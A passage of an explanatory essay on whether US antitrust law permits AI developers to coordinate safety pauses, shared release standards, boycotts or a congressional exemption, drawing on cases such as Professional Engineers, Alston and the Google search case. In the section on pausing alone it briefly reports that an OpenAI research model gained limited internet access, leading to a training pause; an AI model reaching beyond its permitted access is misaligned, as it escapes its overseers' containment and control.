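A loss is much harder to find. Only six days passed between the essay and the complaint, and a subscriber who paid $20 a month spent about $4 in that time. Suppose the agreement immediately cut a chatbot's improvement from 40% a year to 15%, as in the earlier example of a weakened chatbot market. By the sixth day, the chatbot would have been about 0.3% worse than without the agreement, and the subscriber would have overpaid by less than one cent. After a year, the same slowdown would cost each subscriber about $22. The claim could become valuable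 only if there was an agreement, it lasted, and an economist could separate its effect from everything else that changes how fast models improve.

Even assuming an immediate slowdown is generous to the plaintiffs. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so a decision made on 12 September would probably have had little effect on the models customers used that autumn. Google later released Gemini 4. That doesn't prove there was no agreement, since a company can release a good model later than it otherwise would have, but it leaves the plaintiffs without a visible delay as evidence.

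The request for a court order is more promising. Under the Clayton Act, a private plaintiff can seek an injunction by showing only a threatened loss. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the threat comes from an agreement, and the judge would need a specific practice to forbid. An order against "slowing down" would be impossible to enforce, because every developer decides each week how much to spend on research. A ban on exchanging training plans or release dates would be workable, and would resemble the order the carmakers accepted.

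The private suits that followed the carmakers' settlement are a warning for the *Buist* plaintiffs. Farmers claimed that smog had damaged their crops, but in 1973 the federal appeals court that covers California held that they could not recover under the antitrust laws because their loss lay outside the market in which the carmakers had restrained competition. In 1976 the same court refused a request by states and cities to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to cars already on the road, because that would clean the air without restoring competition. Unlike the farmers, the *Buist* plaintiffs are customers in the affected market, but they would face a similar objection if they argued that slower AI development had deprived the public of new medicines.

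The court does not appear to have ruled in *Buist* as of early December 2026. None of the four companies commented immediately when the plaintiffs filed the suit. The next important step would normally be a motion to dismiss, probably based mainly on *Twombly*. OpenAI can also invoke the arbitration clause in its terms of use. The judge in the Microsoft case declined to enforce that clause for Microsoft, but OpenAI has a better claim to it because it is a party to the contract. It would not have the same claim against people who subscribe only to a rival's chatbot.

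### Pausing alone

Two days after the lawsuit began, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to the company's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It was OpenAI's second pause in about five weeks.

Section 1 does not cover a pause like this, because OpenAI promised its rivals nothing. A ChatGPT subscriber may have lost as much as if four companies had agreed to pause for eleven days, but customers who disliked the delay could go elsewhere, and the rivals had good reason to take them. The plaintiffs might argue that OpenAI was carrying out the September agreement. The dates are consistent with that, but OpenAI had an obvious reason of its own to pause, and the plaintiffs would need some sign that the other three had slowed down too. If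 all four had paused for the same eleven days without a similar accident, *Twombly* would be much less of an obstacle.

A pause by one company works well when the danger is inside that company. OpenAI could repair its own containment without help, and its pause gave it time to do so. A pause by one company works less well when the fear is that everyone is moving too fast. The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, wrote in 2026 that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the public deliberation it thought was missing. It expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. That condition would worry an antitrust lawyer because it depends on what rivals do. A shop can decide by itself to close on Sundays, but if it offers to close provided that the shop across the street does too, it has proposed an agreement.

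### Four ways to organise a pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the most detailed scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. Everyone resumes after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, which expose the developers to very different legal risks.

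| Version | What makes developers pause | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure, with each developer deciding for itself | Low, if they exchange no assurances |
| Contractual | A promise to one another | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one evaluator, which tests the models | Medium, depending on whose failure triggers a pause |
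| Legal duty | A statute or regulation | Very low for what the law requires |

The voluntary version is lawful for the same reason that OpenAI's pause was. Its weak point is the warning to other developers. If a company publishes the failed test, its rivals can read it and decide what to do. But if it calls them to ask what they plan to do, their replies begin to look like assurances.

The contractual version carries the most legal risk, and it may also be less useful than it seems. Its appeal is that a developer could sue a rival that broke the contract. But courts generally refuse to enforce promises that violate the Sherman Act, so the rival could argue that the contract was illegal from the start.

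In the auditor version, no developer signs anything with a rival. Felstead considers this more defensible, but notes that one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. A court could treat the contracts as a single agreement, as the Supreme Court did with the letters in *Interstate Circuit*. Much of the problem disappears if each developer has to pause only when its own model fails. Suppose Google's model fails a test on biological weapons. Google pauses, and Anthropic continues until its own model takes the test. The public loses some protection, because Anthropic may be training a model with the same flaw, but Anthropic has not tied its output to Google's.

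A legal duty to slow development removes most of the antitrust risk, because a company that obeys a statute has not conspired with anyone. Amodei's November essay proposes laws that would set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Informal encouragement from officials would not protect developers. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the oil companies pointed out that government employees had known about their buying programme, but the Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity, even if the employees had tacitly approved. Developers would also remain exposed if they agreed to wait longer than the law required.

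### Verification as evidence

A pause is credible only if each developer can check that the others have stopped. Suppose that two developers would each earn $10 billion a year if both held back and $7 billion if both raced. If one raced in secret, it would earn at a rate of $13 billion a year and the other at $4 billion. Without inspection, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that an inspector would discover the cheating after a month, and that both would then race for the rest of the year. The cheater would earn about $1.1 billion in the first month and $6.4 billion in the other eleven. The total of $7.5 billion is less than the $10 billion it would earn by holding back, so both hold back.

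The same figures would describe two sellers who had agreed on a high price. Economists have long understood that secret discounts destroy cartels, so a successful cartel needs a way to detect them. The railways of 1889 required written notice of rate cuts and fined members who cheated, which gave the government a rulebook to show the court. An inspected pause would leave similar evidence because it needs a written trigger, a list of forbidden work, reports from the inspector and a penalty. A plaintiff who obtained those documents would hardly need to argue about *Twombly*. Felstead makes the same point about commitment, notice, verification and penalties, the features that make a pause work.

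Verification has a lawful use as well. An evaluator inside one company can publicly confirm that the company is keeping its published commitments, and this requires no promise from a rival. Amodei's first step works like this, and Anthropic took it alone. The legal risk arises when a second company makes its restraint depend on what the evaluator finds at the first. Developers can reassure the public without going that far, but they can't end the race, because each needs to know that the others will wait.

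A court could also look at whether the developers profit from the agreement. In the example, both earn more by holding back than by racing, so profit alone would explain the agreement. If holding back cost each of them money even when everybody complied, profit would be a poor explanation, and the claim that they feared the technology would be easier to believe.

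## Safety as a justification: the Professional Engineers case

If the subscribers in *Buist* proved that four developers had agreed to slow down, the developers would answer that they were trying to prevent a disaster. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who design bridges and factories, without asking whether it was true.

### The ban on competitive bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics barred them from giving a client any price information that would let the client compare engineers before choosing one. The client had to pick an engineer on background and reputation and only then discuss the fee. If the two could not agree, the client could drop that engineer and start again with another. An engineer whose client insisted on seeing prices first had to withdraw.

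The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts and argued that the ban protected the public. It said that designing a safe and economical structure takes a lot of testing and calculation, so an engineer who wins a job with a low bid will be tempted to skimp. The argument made some economic sense. Engineers' fees came to about 5% of construction costs, while their work determined at least half of those costs. On a $10 million factory, a 20% discount on a $500,000 fee would save the client $100,000, but a hasty design that raised the other costs by 2% would add $190,000.

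The trial judge made no finding on whether low-priced engineering had ever harmed anyone. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that he did not need to, because the question was irrelevant. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that the Society's ban on competitive bidding could protect the public only by keeping fees up, so in defending the ban on safety grounds the Society was in effect conceding that it harmed competition.

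Stevens also explained that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not allow every reasonable argument a defendant might make. A judge asks whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress settled that question in 1890. Congress assumed that competition improves quality, service, safety and durability as well as price. Stevens accepted that there might be exceptions, but he would not let judges look for them. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all be dangerous, and he thought an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

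The Court left everyone free to care more about safety than price. A client may ignore price, and an engineer may refuse to quote until he understands the job. In its defence, the Society cited a law in which Congress told federal agencies to choose engineers in roughly the way the Society preferred. Stevens replied that one buyer's decision to ignore price does not allow the sellers to make that decision for every other buyer.

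Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the ban was illegal but thought Stevens had gone too far. Blackmun would have struck it down only because it was much too broad, covering simple jobs and expert clients as well as hard jobs and naive clients. He worried that Stevens's reasoning could also forbid rules that reduce competition a little but are still worth having, such as a medical association's minimum standard for certifying doctors, which keeps some people out of the profession. A rule that keeps unsafe AI models off the market has the same structure.

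The majority's position is still easier to defend in court. If safety could outweigh competition, a judge would have to decide how many dollars of higher prices a saved life is worth, using evidence mostly supplied by the companies that profit from those prices. Stevens did leave room for some safety restrictions in a footnote. Courts had upheld sales restrictions meant to protect the public from a dangerous product, or the seller from lawsuits, as long as they did not harm competition. His example was a maker of hair products that kept its professional lines out of ordinary shops, a vertical restriction very different from an agreement among rivals not to compete.

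### Dentists and college athletes

The Indiana dentists who refused to send X-rays to insurers also argued from safety, saying that an X-ray alone is a poor basis for diagnosis, so insurers who relied on one would deny payment for treatment that patients needed. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a unanimous Court treated this as the same argument the engineers had made, because the dentists were claiming that customers would make dangerous choices if they got the information they wanted.

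The Court also found the argument weak on the facts. Nobody had shown that any patient had been harmed, and only licensed dentists working for the insurers could recommend refusing a claim. An official of the state dental association, who later helped to found the Federation, had told colleagues in 1974, "The name of the game is money." The justices added that the evidence would have failed "even if" concern for patients could sometimes justify such an agreement. That wording leaves slight room for the defense, although the rest of the passage seems to rule it out.

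In *Alston*, the NCAA asked for gentler treatment because it served the social aim of higher education. The Supreme Court replied that it had regularly refused such requests and cited two examples, one of them the engineers' case. The other involved lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people accused of crimes and in 1983 refused new cases until the city raised their pay. In 1990 the Court was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that better pay had brought better representation, but it still held the boycott illegal. A group that thinks its industry is special must ask Congress for an exemption.

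Yet the trial judge had partly accepted the NCAA's argument that amateurism attracts viewers. Education counted only as something customers wanted, not as a social good. So AI developers need to explain how their safety agreement gives customers something that competition alone would not.

### A quality that buyers cannot judge

A hospital cannot easily tell whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice once in ten thousand answers. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this kind of ignorance can ruin a market. Suppose a carefully tested model costs $30 per user to supply and is worth $40 to the hospital, while a careless one costs $10 and is worth $15. If half the models on sale are careless and the hospital cannot tell which, it will pay at most $27.50, the average value. At that price the careful developer loses $2.50 per user, so it leaves the market and the hospital can buy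 only the careless model.

Common tests with published results solve this problem, and they fit the doctrine well because they help buyers compare products, which the engineers' ban prevented. The Court gave the idea more weight in *California Dental* (1999), which concerned a dental association's limits on advertising discounts and quality. The justices held, five to four, that a quick look was not enough to condemn the limits. Patients find it hard to check dentists' claims, so rules against misleading advertisements might help competition.

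The argument supports a label much better than it supports a ban. Once the hospital knows which model is unsafe, it can avoid it, and the developers do not need to agree to keep that model off the market. If they responded that ordinary users will not understand a test report, the plaintiff could propose a simple seal or warning, which would be less restrictive than withholding the product.

### Trust that enlarges the market

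An accident at one AI company may scare customers away from all of them. This gives each developer too little reason to spend money on safety, because its rivals get part of the benefit. Suppose a $60 million testing programme at one developer would raise the profits of the whole industry by $160 million, split evenly among four developers. A developer that tested alone would gain $40 million, for a net loss of $20 million. If all four tested, each would spend $60 million and gain $160 million.

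A promise by all four to run the tests could therefore attract customers who would otherwise stay away, and courts accept increased sales as a benefit. In *Sylvania* the Court accepted similar reasoning about television dealers, who will not pay to promote a brand if the shop next door gets the sales. The developers would need evidence, though, and the NCAA's economist was unconvincing because he had never studied demand. Records showing that banks or hospitals refused to buy AI models until somebody tested them would be much stronger evidence than an executive's opinion that the public is nervous.

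The restriction also has to be proportionate to the trust it gains. If testing takes two weeks, a promise not to release a model during those weeks looks like part of the programme. A promise to wait another six months needs its own justification, and most existing customers would probably see only a worse service. The developers could not justify the longer wait by saying that slower progress makes people calmer, unless calmer people buy more.

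### Harm to people outside the transaction

The main fear about frontier AI is that it will hurt people who never bought it. A model might help someone release a dangerous virus, for example, and most of the victims would have no contract with the developer. Economists call this an externality, a harm to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller.

Suppose customers would gain $2 billion from getting a model in March instead of June, but three more months of testing would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost other people $5 trillion. On average, the delay prevents $5 billion of harm, so it is worth the $2 billion loss to customers. Under the rule of reason, a judge would count the $2 billion and ignore the $5 billion.

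This is the most important argument, but it does not fit the doctrine. Stevens assumed that competition favours safety because buyers can choose the safer offer, yet buyers have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The developers cannot say that the Court overlooked this problem, because drivers who cross a bridge have not usually hired its engineer, and the Court still refused to protect the public by "conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers".

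A federal appeals court in Chicago went further than the Supreme Court in 1983, when chiropractors sued the American Medical Association for telling doctors not to work with them. The court allowed the association to defend itself by showing that its main motive was a genuine and objectively reasonable concern for scientific patient care, and that nothing less restrictive would have worked. The association lost even under this test. Developers could try the same argument, but *Alston* makes it harder to win with.

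Even without any agreement, liability law could give a developer a reason to wait until June if it expected to pay for the accident. However, no company could pay $5 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit is too small to make the developer as careful as it should be.

### Common release standards

The simplest kind of release standard is a shared set of tests. Each company runs them, publishes the results and decides for itself whether to release. This should raise few antitrust problems because the companies have not limited what they sell.

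The agreement is harder to defend if the companies promise not to release a model until it passes. The promise delays a product that customers want, so a plaintiff could show harm fairly easily if the delay were more than trivial. The developers could cite better information and greater trust as benefits, but the plaintiff would suggest that they release the model with its failing score and let buyers decide. The developers' best reply is that a failing model endangers people who are not buyers, though courts ignore that kind of harm. A judge might well uphold a short waiting period while testers finish their work, but a rule that keeps failed models off the market indefinitely is much more vulnerable to challenge, even if it is more useful.

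*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how much it matters who writes a standard. A private fire-safety association published an electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. In 1980 it considered whether to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, a competitor to steel tubing. The steel companies recruited 230 new members to attend the annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the leading plastic manufacturer $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. The steel companies argued that they had been trying to influence governments, which is normally lawful, but the Supreme Court held them liable for what they had done inside a private association.

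The Court recognised that safety standards can benefit buyers, and explained that courts usually apply the rule of reason to them if the association bases its standards on expert judgment and keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have trouble meeting these conditions if the three companies controlled the votes. The companies might require developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, which would exclude every open-weight model. This rule has a real safety reason, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but it would also remove some of the three companies' cheapest competitors. A judge would trust the rule more if independent experts had written it and published their reasons.

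### Refusing to deal with firms that reject the standard

A standard has more force if companies that reject it suffer for it. In the 1930s, 176 makers of women's clothes tried this against competitors who sold cheaper copies of their designs. They formed a guild and refused to sell to shops that stocked the copies. The guild sent its members white cards naming the shops that cooperated and red cards naming those that didn't. It employed shoppers to inspect stores, ran its own courts to decide what counted as a copy, audited members' books and fined them for cheating. About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them because they feared losing their supplies.

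In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the Court condemned the scheme and called the guild "an extra-governmental agency". It held that the FTC had been right not to hear evidence that the boycott was reasonable, and that the boycott would be illegal even if copying designs broke the law in every state. The scheme had also grown well beyond copying, as the guild limited the discounts its members could offer and cooperated in regulating the days for special sales.

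AI developers have a complaint much like the guild's, since a company that distils their models also sells a cheaper copy. Suppose the leading developers agreed to cut off any business that used a model from a company that had rejected their release standard or distilled their models. That agreement would closely resemble the guild's red cards, and its good purpose would probably not save it. The Court took a similar view in *Radiant Burners* (1961), where a gas industry association had refused its seal of approval to a heater. Refusing the seal might have been defensible, but the manufacturer also alleged that gas companies would not supply gas to anyone who used the heater.

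Not every joint exclusion is illegal per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without an explanation or a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices but lost its share of the profits, about $10,000 in its last year. The Supreme Court held that expulsion is not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something its rivals need to compete. It sent the case back to the appeals court to consider under the rule of reason.

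Under this precedent, the outcome for an AI standards body depends on what the excluded company loses. If it loses only the body's seal, its customers can decide how much the seal matters. Losing access to a shared library of jailbreaks would be more serious, though the company could build its own unless the library were far better than anything one company could make. The most serious loss would be compute. If the largest developers told their cloud providers to stop serving a company that rejected the standard, and those providers owned most of the suitable chips, the company might have nowhere to train its models. That would fit the Court's description, in the dentists' case, of the typical per se boycott, in which powerful companies pressure suppliers or customers to avoid a competitor.

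A cloud provider may still refuse such a customer on its own. The shop in *Northwest* also complained that it had received no hearing, and the Court answered that the Sherman Act does not require one. Fair procedure still helps a standards body because it is evidence that the body rejected a model for being unsafe. An unexplained rejection of a fast-growing competitor makes people suspect the motive.

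### Asking Congress

The Court has repeatedly told industries to take arguments like these to Congress, and some have succeeded. Stevens listed farm cooperatives, insurers, newspapers, and the railways and road carriers that set rates jointly. The railways had lost in the Supreme Court in 1897 and 1898, but in 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto and allowed them to set rates together if a federal commission approved their agreement. The approval requirement is a useful model because it let public officials see the agreement before the companies could rely on it.

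In 2026 a group of senators tried to do something similar for AI. Earlier that year they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The defence bill is attractive because Congress passes one every year, even when other legislation stalls. But the day before that report, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance of any action on AI before the November elections was essentially gone, although a few senators were still trying.

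Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, who wrote the *Just Security* article on antitrust fears, defended a bill intended to protect legitimate cooperation against AI security risks. Such protection would be most useful for sharing jailbreak warnings and evidence of distillation, where the public has little to lose from rivals talking. Protecting an agreement about the pace of development would be a much bigger step, because Congress would be letting the companies decide how long customers wait. Congress would probably want an official to approve the terms.

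Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI could start without an exemption. A government waiver would give only partial protection, because it would not stop private suits such as *Buist*.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 might let the president do more. Under it, officials can help competitors draw up a voluntary agreement that meets a threat to national defence. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The government used this law in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody knows whether a court would accept a slowdown in AI as national defence, but talks about protecting models from foreign theft seem to fit the law well.

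The administration has shown little enthusiasm for special treatment, and the FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, has a sound economic reason to be suspicious of companies that want both safety rules and an exemption. Safety rules can make it more expensive to enter the market, and an exemption lets existing companies cooperate, so together they could protect the leaders from new rivals and from one another. An innocent explanation for asking for both is that a company worried about the technology would accept whichever solution came first.

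Hanley and Rao oppose the exemption but propose a way to structure safety discussions until Washington provides better leadership. Their proposal is reasonable for tests and warnings, which existing law mostly allows. It is less helpful to someone who thinks the danger calls for a binding slowdown, because a naked agreement to sell less is unlawful however the meetings are run.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts specifically about rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities, and almost none of them wanted Congress to exempt even these agreements. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that officials could lawfully weigh safety against competition, or would do it well. That expert preferred guidance partly because agencies can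 easily change or withdraw it. Companies may see that as the main defect of guidance, since the agencies withdrew their last guidelines and do not appear to have replaced them.

Another panellist thought the major developers had shown they could not be trusted to limit the risks themselves, and wanted regulation in advance. Regulation seems a better way to achieve a slowdown than an exemption. An exemption would permit four companies to slow down while a fifth carried on, and the four would choose the pace. A statute could bind all five and let someone who doesn't sell AI models set the pace. An exemption would still be easier to write, because Congress would not have to decide what a dangerous model is.

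No antitrust exemption for AI companies appears to have become law by early December 2026. The defence bill usually passes in December, so senators may have another chance to use it to pass one.

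## Speed and cost of case-by-case judgment: the Google search case

Without a statute, a court that declines to apply the per se rule has to judge each AI agreement by its effects, which can take years. The government's case against Google over internet search shows how long a full inquiry lasts and what a judge can do when the market changes during the case.

The government sued under Section 2 because it accused a single company of protecting a monopoly. A plaintiff in such a case must prove monopoly power, which Section 1 does not require. The rest of the inquiry closely resembles the rule of reason. Carrier and Lemley (2025), in *Rule or Reason?*, trace the resemblance back to *Standard Oil*. The case is also relevant to AI because Google's contracts were exclusive distribution deals of the kind AI developers sign.

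### Six years of *United States v. Google*

Google paid Apple, Samsung, phone networks and browser makers to make it the preset search engine on their products. These payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. People rarely change a preset, and half of all American searches went through positions the contracts covered, so rivals received too few searches to improve their own results. Google's share of general search rose from 80% in 2009 to about 89% in 2020. The judge, Amit Mehta, rejected every justification Google offered, so he never had to weigh harm against benefit. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviews the history of the case and sets out the remedy.

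| Date | Stage | Place of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | Complaint | None |
| September to November 2023 | Trial on liability | No witness called it a near-term threat to search engines |
| 5 August 2024 | Ruling that Google broke the law | Might transform search, but had not replaced it |
| April to May 2025 | Hearing on the remedy | Central from the first witness |
| 2 September 2025 | Ruling on the remedy | Covered by the order, and a reason for leniency |
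| 2026 | Appeals by both sides | Argument possible from 9 December |

The government tried to look ahead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2020) described voice assistants, smart speakers and cars as the next places where people would search, and accused Google of shutting rivals out of those markets too. Mehta dismissed the part about assistants and connected devices in 2023, before the trial, when ChatGPT was already several months old. Lima-Strong (2025), in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, notes that in 2020 there was little sign that this technology would become one of the biggest factors in the case.

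AI affected the remedy in two opposite ways. First, it made the order broader. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser, voice assistant or Gemini chatbot, and it accepted that the ban should cover the last two. Google must also share part of its search index and some data about users' searches with qualified competitors. Google objected that chatbots were outside the markets in the lawsuit. Mehta answered that chatbots and search engines both meet a broad range of information needs, which makes chatbots a threat to Google's dominance. He rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify. His precedent was the 2002 order against Microsoft, which covered server software even though the trial had been about programs such as the Netscape browser.

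Second, AI made Mehta more willing to let Google keep paying for preset positions. His main reason for refusing a ban was the harm it could do to other companies. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, feared it might go out of business, and Apple could have kept Google as its preset search engine without being paid, saving Google billions. He also thought the payments had become easier to tolerate since the trial. Investors who once avoided search start-ups were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, so a rival with a better product had some hope of outbidding Google. He said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

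AI explains only part of the ruling. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome mainly because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints, which would have been true even without ChatGPT.

The evidence that chatbots were weakening Google's hold on search was mixed. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. But Google's own AI summaries had raised its American searches by 1.5% to 2%, and no rival had taken any of its market share. Mehta remarked that the remedy required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which judges are not good at.

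### Whether the case came too late

The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* concludes that innovation and competition in search "do not wait for judges". By 2025, ChatGPT had probably unsettled Google more than the lawsuit had. But the conclusion depends on the period considered. By Mehta's account, the market had been frozen for more than ten years, and Google's rivals in 2015 could not have known that a chatbot would eventually challenge it.

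The lawsuit also changed Google's behaviour before the judge ordered anything. A few weeks before the remedy hearing, Google sent letters to three Android partners waiving terms that had limited their freedom to install rival AI assistants. Three days before the hearing, it signed a contract allowing Samsung to use other search engines and chatbots. A company that expects an unfavourable order has good reason to drop its worst terms early, so judging a case's speed by the date of its final judgment makes it look slower than it is.

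Google is still making the payments, however. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision that allowed them. The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, which would be more than six years after the complaint. The two sides are still arguing before Mehta about what his order requires.

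Google's contracts were still in place after six years, but AI contracts change faster. ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in October 2025 over the limits on OpenAI's compute, and Microsoft gave up what remained of those limits the same month. A court can still award damages for an agreement that has ended, but forbidding it then does little for competition. AI models change even faster than the contracts. OpenAI moved from GPT-3 to GPT-4o between the complaint against Google and the ruling on liability.

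### How rule-of-reason cases end

Most cases end much sooner than Google's, and nearly always in the defendant's favour. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, has counted how federal judges disposed of rule-of-reason cases since 1977, the year of *Sylvania*. His second study, *The Rule of Reason* (Carrier 2009), started from a search that found 738 cases, 222 of which had reached a final judgment under the rule.

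| Period | Final judgments | Plaintiff failed to show harm to competition | Judge weighed harm against benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1977 to February 1999 | 495 | 84% | 20 |
| February 1999 to May 2009 | 222 | 97% | 5 |
| May 2009 to February 2021 | 180 | Nearly all | 1 |

Carrier and Lemley apply the 97% figure to the whole modern era, but it applies only to the second period. The share across all 897 cases is 90%, as cited in *Alston*. Either way, courts rarely weigh, having done so in 26 cases in 44 years.

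In the second period, defendants won 221 of the 222 cases. The exception was a government suit against Visa and Mastercard, which had forbidden their member banks to issue American Express or Discover cards. Of the 215 plaintiffs who failed at the first step, 98 lost at least partly because they had not shown market power. Anyone suing an AI developer may have the same difficulty, because market shares in AI are so unreliable.

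One of the five cases in which judges weighed the two sides bears on safety standards. A California hospital with 100% of the local market had set minimum training requirements for doctors who performed caesarean sections, and these kept family doctors out. In 2001 the federal appeals court for the region accepted that the rule harmed competition but also that it protected patients' health. The court found no milder rule that would work as well and decided that the benefit offset the harm. The precedent is limited, because a hospital choosing its own doctors differs greatly from four rivals agreeing on a release date. But the same court would hear an appeal in *Buist*, and in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023) it kept the weighing as a fourth step, even though the Supreme Court had described only three in *Alston*.

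Carrier and Lemley think the fourth step, weighing harms against benefits, should be compulsory everywhere. If a judge stops after the third, an agreement that does enormous harm and a little good survives whenever nobody can think of a less harmful alternative. Judges avoid weighing because the economics is hard, but Carrier and Lemley argue that every shortcut also relies on an economic judgment, often a bad one.

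### What the counts leave out

Carrier counted only final judgments. He left out cases in which the judge refused to dismiss the claim or end it before trial, and he could not trace unreported jury verdicts. His figures therefore omit plaintiffs who survive those early motions and then settle. The passengers who collected $60 million from two airlines would be missing, as would X and xAI in their suit against Apple.

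The distortion could be large. Suppose 100 plaintiffs sue. Judges dismiss 45 of the claims, 50 survive and settle, and five go to trial, where the plaintiffs win two. The success rate would be two out of 50 final judgments, or 4%, although 52 of the 100 plaintiffs got something. Treble damages give defendants a particular reason to settle strong claims, so the cases that reach judgment are probably weaker than average.

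Selection also works in the other direction. Lawyers who take antitrust cases for a share of the winnings know these odds, and they turn away clients whose claims might have been good but would have been expensive to prove. Those claims are never counted. Carrier's figures are therefore poor evidence of how many agreements were harmless, but much better evidence that the difficulty lies in proving a market and an effect. A reform that only made it easier to weigh harms against benefits would change very few cases.

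### The cost of mistakes

Frank Easterbrook gave the classic argument for caution in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). Judges will make mistakes under any test, and Easterbrook thought it was worse to condemn a useful agreement than to permit a harmful one. The high prices caused by a harmful agreement attract new sellers, who eventually undercut it, but a precedent against a useful practice binds everyone else, and competition cannot bring the practice back. He therefore wanted simple filters, such as a requirement of market power, to end doubtful cases early.

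The reasoning behind this, which economists call error-cost analysis, adds up the losses from useful agreements that the law wrongly stops, the harm from bad ones that it misses, and the cost of litigation. A flat rule is cheap to apply but leads to many mistakes of one kind, while a case-by-case standard leads to fewer mistakes but costs more. Suppose developers sign 100 agreements of some new type. Thirty are harmful and cost the public $100 million each, and 70 are useful and worth $40 million each. Judges who examine them stop 12 of the harmful ones and, by mistake, five of the useful ones, at a total litigation cost of $500 million.

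| Approach (losses in billions of dollars) | Useful agreements stopped | Harm missed | Litigation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Allow all | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Judge each one immediately | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Judge each one after half the harm is done | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

Delay turns case-by-case judgment from the best of these approaches into the worst. The example leaves out deterrence. A company that expects to pay treble damages may never sign the harmful agreement, even if the court is slow. This deterrent works when customers can prove their loss, which is hard for a product that never appeared.

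Easterbrook's assumption that markets correct themselves looks stronger in AI than in most industries. If four developers agreed to charge too much for an ordinary model, companies running open-weight models could undercut them within weeks. But he assumed that newcomers can enter, and some agreements work by keeping them out. Google's contracts deprived its rivals of the searches they needed to improve, so its position strengthened over time. An exclusive deal that tied up most advanced chips could have a similar effect.

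The value of a lawsuit also depends on how quickly new sellers would have ended the harm without it. Suppose an agreement costs customers $100 million a month, and a court needs 46 months to end it, roughly the time from complaint to liability ruling in *Google*. If new sellers would have broken the agreement after a year, the court's order prevents no harm. If they would have needed ten years, the order prevents 74 months of harm, or $7.4 billion. Quick correction seems more likely for the price of an existing model, and slow correction for control of chips or of a phone's preset assistant.

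Carrier and Lemley object that judges, too afraid of wrong bans, have narrowed the per se rule almost out of existence and then ended most of the remaining cases early. Agreements too complicated to ban by a simple rule are also too complicated to allow by one. *A Theory of Antitrust Limits* adds that the limits of American and European antitrust law rest mostly on practical considerations, and that how to set better ones is an empirical question whose answer depends on context. It seems right to treat AI agreements this way, since leniency that is sensible for one type can be harmful for another.

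### Presumptions that shift the burden

A court can take a middle course between a ban and a full inquiry by presuming harm from a few facts and making the defendant disprove it, as in "quick look" review. A law article summarised by PYMNTS proposes a general version of this approach, in which the plaintiff would need strong proof of market power but only light proof of an anticompetitive act.

*FTC v. Actavis* (2013) shows how long case-by-case judgment can take. The owner of a patented testosterone gel had paid makers of cheaper copies to stay off the market for years, and the FTC wanted the Supreme Court to presume that such payments were illegal. The Court chose the rule of reason instead, by five votes to three. The FTC had sued in 2009, and the case did not end until 2019. California wrote the presumption into its own law that year.

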